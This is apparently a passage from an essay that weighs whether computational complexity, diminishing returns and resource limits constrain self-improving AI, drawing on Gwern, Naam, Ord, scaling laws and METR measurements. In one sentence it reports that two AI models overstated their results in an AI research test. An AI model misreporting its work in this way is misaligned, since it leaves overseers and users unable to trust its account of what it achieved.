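The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and an OpenAI model proved in 2026, gave the critics some support. In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find, because each choice forces the next. But Khot conjectured that, when the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games where nearly all the constraints can hold together from games where almost none can.

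The conjecture is important because it implies similar hardness for many other problems. The Max-Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A random division gets half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient method that guarantees, on average, about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. Håstad had shown that guaranteeing more than about 94.1 per cent is NP-hard. The Unique Games theorem lowers that threshold to about 87.8 per cent, so no efficient algorithm can improve on Goemans and Williamson's guarantee unless P = NP. Aaronson adds that OpenAI's work includes direct proofs for Max-Cut and a wide family of similar problems.

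Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, had this kind of limit in mind in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argued that AI would not improve itself at a runaway exponential rate, though he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. One of his reasons was computational complexity. He acknowledged that much of the theory concerns the worst case and that AI researchers rely on heuristics, but wrote that there are "fundamental limits to the quality of these heuristics". He thought some classes of problem would defeat even a superhuman intelligence that accepted approximate answers.

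Walsh's argument is harder to answer than Naam's, because it isn't refuted by the fact that an approximate answer is often enough. If P ≠ NP, the theorem shows that he was right about Max-Cut, provided that solving it well means guaranteeing more than 87.8 per cent of the best possible cut on every network. Fortnow's 2016 post on the blog Computational Complexity gave another example, the problem of choosing the fewest points that touch every link in a network. A simple method never chooses more than twice as many points as necessary, but the theorem implies that guaranteeing any fixed factor below two is NP-hard.

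But these are still worst-case results. To prove one, a theorist translates arbitrary hard problems into networks that look nothing like most of those an engineer would draw. If the links can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing, an efficient algorithm finds the best division. On other networks, a heuristic may get 99 per cent of the best possible number of links, even if no one can guarantee that in advance. The limit supports Walsh's doubts about unlimited improvement, but it applies to humans too, so it does little to support premise 3.

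### P versus NP

None of these results settles whether P = NP, which was still an open problem in late November 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that computing the permanent, which is defined like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after the refutation of ETH, and these proofs raised it to 96. On 25 November, he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far away.

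A proof of P ≠ NP would settle only one of the assumptions behind premise 2. A proof of P = NP might have no practical use, since the algorithm that proved it could be as galactic as the ones that refuted ETH. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards agency NIST, as saying that such a proof would make almost all cryptography theoretically breakable, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

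### Cryptography

The complexity argument is strongest in cryptography, where the inputs are hard by design and an approximate answer is usually worthless, so most of Gwern's ways around hardness don't help. If an attacker's guess at a modern 128-bit encryption key has a single wrong bit, decrypting with it produces gibberish.

The complexity theorist who debated Gwern online around 2016, under the name lazygraduatestudent, gave encryption as an example of a limit on superintelligence, arguing that under plausible assumptions humans could use it to stop a superintelligence from reading their messages. Gwern agreed that an AI couldn't find a modern key by brute force, but replied that attackers target the devices at either end. For example, an AI might send a drone to listen to someone typing.

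The essay supports this with documents Edward Snowden leaked from the US National Security Agency. The agency planted bugs in computers it intercepted in the post, tapped the private cables between data centres and hacked companies it could have ordered to hand over data. Gwern concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring large numbers, on which some encryption depends, is often among the least important influences on a system's security.

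In response, the critic imagined two people who throw away their computers and build devices, connected by a wire, that contain only a text editor and RSA encryption. To read their messages, an AI would have to break RSA or get physical access to a device, and the humans would know exactly what to guard. Gwern replied that people also know they can avoid losing money on Wall Street by buying low and selling high.

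The critic wanted to show that an AI would not be omnipotent, and the two devices do show this if the encryption holds. Gwern's reply shows that people can still be vulnerable when the mathematics is secure. A one-time pad would also have been a better choice than RSA, which a large quantum computer could break. With a one-time pad, the two people share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. An eavesdropper with any amount of computing power then learns nothing beyond the message's length, because every message of that length is equally compatible with what was sent. This secrecy doesn't depend on any hardness conjecture, although the devices still need guarding.

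Attackers can also sometimes break the mathematics itself instead of bypassing it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but its designers withdrew it the day after the report. For a system with 128 bits of strength, halving would cut an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a much bigger practical change than the refutation of ETH made to satisfiability.

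HAWK was not in use, and as of 28 November AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption, according to Basu and Sabin. But Aaronson expects some of the new algorithms to break systems now in use. He also says several reliable sources have made him "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back at least one major cryptographic result, though he is much less confident about what it is.

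## Computing resources, diminishing returns and compounding advantages

The last part of Gwern's reply to premise 3 is that an agent can solve larger problems by running more computers, as well as by using better algorithms. Naam's model of self-improving AI depends heavily on the assumption that resources are fixed. Gwern objects that nobody has yet reached a limit on how much computation people can do on Earth.

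### Naam's model of self-improvement

Naam supposed that designing a mind might be an N² problem, so that a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work to design. In his original post, he imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it and calculated that its successor would be only 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI. Gwern quotes this figure and objects that the AI could do better by copying itself. The figure was wrong because Naam had divided by the square root of two (about 1.41) instead of multiplying by it. In the corrected post, Naam writes that the successor would be 40 per cent more intelligent and the one after that a further 19 per cent, "topping out at an overall doubling".

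Gwern's objection about copying still applies to the corrected version. Its numbers follow only if each AI has the same amount of time to design its successor and starts from scratch. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the first AI's is 2, the square of each new AI's intelligence is four times its designer's intelligence, which gives 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4. An AI at level 4 would spend all its design time producing an AI only as intelligent as itself.

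Suppose instead that an AI keeps improving the same design, so that work accumulates. If I is its intelligence and I² measures the work done so far, then I² grows at the rate I, and intelligence rises at a constant rate. If the number of copies also rises in proportion to I, perhaps because a better AI earns the money for more hardware, the work proceeds at the rate I² and intelligence grows exponentially.

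| Assumption | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI designs a successor from scratch in a fixed time | (next I)² = 4I | Levels off at twice the first AI |
| One AI works continuously on the same design | d(I²)/dt = I | Steady growth without limit |
| The number of copies also grows with I | d(I²)/dt = I² | Exponential growth |

The difficulty is N² in all three rows. Naam also thought it might be exponential. In that case, one AI working alone would improve only about as fast as the logarithm of time, but exponentially growing resources would again produce steady improvement. The outcome therefore depends on the available resources as well as the complexity of the design problem. Naam acknowledged part of this in 2014, when he noted that the curves in his second post left out new hardware from elsewhere.

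Naam's main real-world example fits the third row better than the first. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. He points out that this loop produced no sudden takeoff, because computing power's doubling time stayed roughly constant. But a constant doubling time is exponential growth, and it continued for far more than one doubling.

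Hertling agreed with Naam in 2014 that there would be no hard takeoff, but for a more practical reason. He imagined an AI that runs on 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself, each needing ten hours of training and two of checking. Testing them one after another would take 1.4 years. Hertling thought the AI would be too large to run many tests at once, but an owner with ten times as many computers could finish in about seven weeks.

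He expected a "soft takeoff" instead. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers at first will need 100 after ten years and one after twenty. People could then run it everywhere, as they already did with chess programs, or run a single copy thousands of times faster. This argument does not assume any improvement in the AI's design, so Naam's model does not apply to it.

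### Limits on an intelligence explosion

More recent models treat the time each round takes as a separate quantity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation economists commonly use, dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. Growth is linear when r = 0 and exponential when r = 1, as in the second and third rows of the table. When r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

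Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues that this last result depends on treating progress as continuous. In reality, a person or an AI must design, train and test each new system, and he calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so capability stays finite however much each round adds. Capability can reach infinity only if the rounds keep getting shorter, as in Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example, where computing speeds double after two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

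Nobody expects infinite capability, and Ord lists several places where growth might level off much earlier. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, the best neural network may be far below the best possible algorithm, and training data may lack the information that some skills require. He thinks growth could plausibly be exponential at human speed, accelerate as AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential, and then plateau. Naam's conclusion that progress levels off is compatible with this, but his estimate that it does so after one doubling came from arbitrary assumptions in his model.

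Self-improvement could still be fast and dangerous on Ord's account. If research ran ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, even with no change in the shape of the curve. He also warns that nobody can tell from a limited stretch of data whether an explosion is under way, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at levels of capability that no AI has reached.

### Whether AI can yet improve AI

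Naam has since replaced his analogy with an estimate based on data. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (27 September 2026), he calculates that the self-improvement loop would need to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress and says he could be wrong.

One test supports his view that AI systems are not yet good enough at research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results. Two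 newer models did better, but they had already learned of the technique, so their results do not measure the ability to invent it.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

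These are three research problems in all, and AI can speed up research without inventing anything. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because, according to Salvaggio, Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

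In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation for the doubling, which is that Anthropic may have got the same one-off boost that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused that. If Anthropic's doubling had the same cause, it is little evidence of whether the loop is getting stronger.

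Even if AI did cause the acceleration, the loop might not sustain itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence of continuing acceleration. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) reports that people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

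### Scaling laws and efficiency

The returns to computing power in AI diminish, and researchers have measured how fast. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Its loss is low if it gives a high probability to the words that come next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a small power of compute, the total number of operations used in training. With an exponent near 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

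Loss kept falling slowly after 2020, but the models went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous theorems. A critic in 2020 could have used this curve as a modern version of Naam's argument, but a small improvement in prediction can bring a large improvement in what a model can do, and no one can work out how large from the loss curve alone.

Developers can also lower the loss without buying more hardware, by making better use of each operation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, says better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

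This is good evidence for Gwern's claim that implementation matters. A method that needs a tenth as many operations has the same effect as ten times the hardware. But on the 2020 curve, that effect is the same 11 per cent improvement, so efficiency gains also have diminishing returns unless they change the curve itself.

Something of that kind may have happened in 2026. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and about 17 per cent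 a year after it.

The sudden bend may exaggerate how much research sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks any other explanation should have to be shown to be better. The data can't settle the matter because they show only when OpenAI released better models, not when its researchers had the ideas behind them.

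Pretraining is also only one part of training a model. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. A developer whose returns from pretraining are shrinking can therefore spend its money on other methods.

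### Small edges and the chess example

Premise 4 is that solving slightly larger problems earns only slightly more. Gwern's best counterexamples come from competition. A delivery firm with revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million makes $3 million. If better route planning cuts its costs by 2 per cent, its profit rises by about 65 per cent. But its rivals can buy the same software, and competition will then force the firms to pass most of the savings on to customers. The firm's advantage will not last, though the gain to society may still be large.

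Premise 5 says that slightly greater rewards stay small in the long run. Against it, Gwern compares the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, with the rating of the 2016 program Komodo. The ratings are 2882 and 3358, and the standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94 points per game.

Gwern treats this as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game and correctly calculates that Komodo would then win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The expected score counts a draw as half a point, so it isn't quite a probability of winning, but allowing for draws would not weaken Gwern's conclusion. The comparison is also rough because the two ratings come from separate groups of opponents.

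More seriously, Komodo's advantage was never slight. Small edges become decisive only over many repetitions. A player who wins 55 per cent of games, with no draws, wins only about 59 per cent of five-game matches, and would need a match of more than 500 games to be 99 per cent sure of winning. Gwern's other mechanism works faster. If success is the product of several factors, as it may be in science, improving five of them by 10 per cent each raises the result by 61 per cent.

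Chess also shows that whether returns diminish can depend on the scale used to measure them. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone who says AI progress is slowing has to explain why their scale is the one that matters.

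### Reliability over long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that has to complete many steps without a mistake. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step has an even chance of getting through 69 steps, while one that is 99.9 per cent reliable has an even chance of getting through 693. The second agent scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

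Akshit Sinha and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Larger models stayed accurate for many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were perfect on a single step. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, though models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this.

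Errors are therefore not independent, as the simple calculation assumes, and the dependence can help or hurt. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes raises its reliability from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent. Errors can also cluster in particular tasks. An agent that gets every step right on 99 per cent of tasks and every step wrong on the rest has the same average reliability per step, but it finishes a 69-step task 99 per cent of the time, compared with half the time if errors were independent. More reliable steps won't help it with the remaining tasks, which require a skill it doesn't have.

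METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* puts the more recent doubling time at about 3.5 months.

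These figures make Premise 4 look weak, since task length grew more than a thousandfold while prediction improved slowly. But succeeding half the time is a low standard. If failures were equally likely in every minute of work, a model with a 12-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria, and Ord notes that they go up to only 16 hours, so they can no longer measure the best models properly. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

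### Effects on productivity and science

The complexity argument was about AI's consequences, which benchmark scores and time horizons don't measure. National productivity figures come closer, but they reflect everything that affects output per hour, so they cannot show how much of the growth came from AI.

Small differences in growth matter in the long run, as Gwern says. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent is about a third larger after 30 years. But the extra growth has to continue throughout, and nobody can tell from one year's figure whether it will. Gwern cites Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. This may be true of AI, but the saying would fit the early years of a disappointing technology equally well.

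In science, premise 4 can be right for reasons unrelated to complexity theory. If a laboratory can run only ten experiments a month, an AI that suggests a thousand good ones is little more useful than one that suggests a hundred, unless it is also better at choosing which ten to run.
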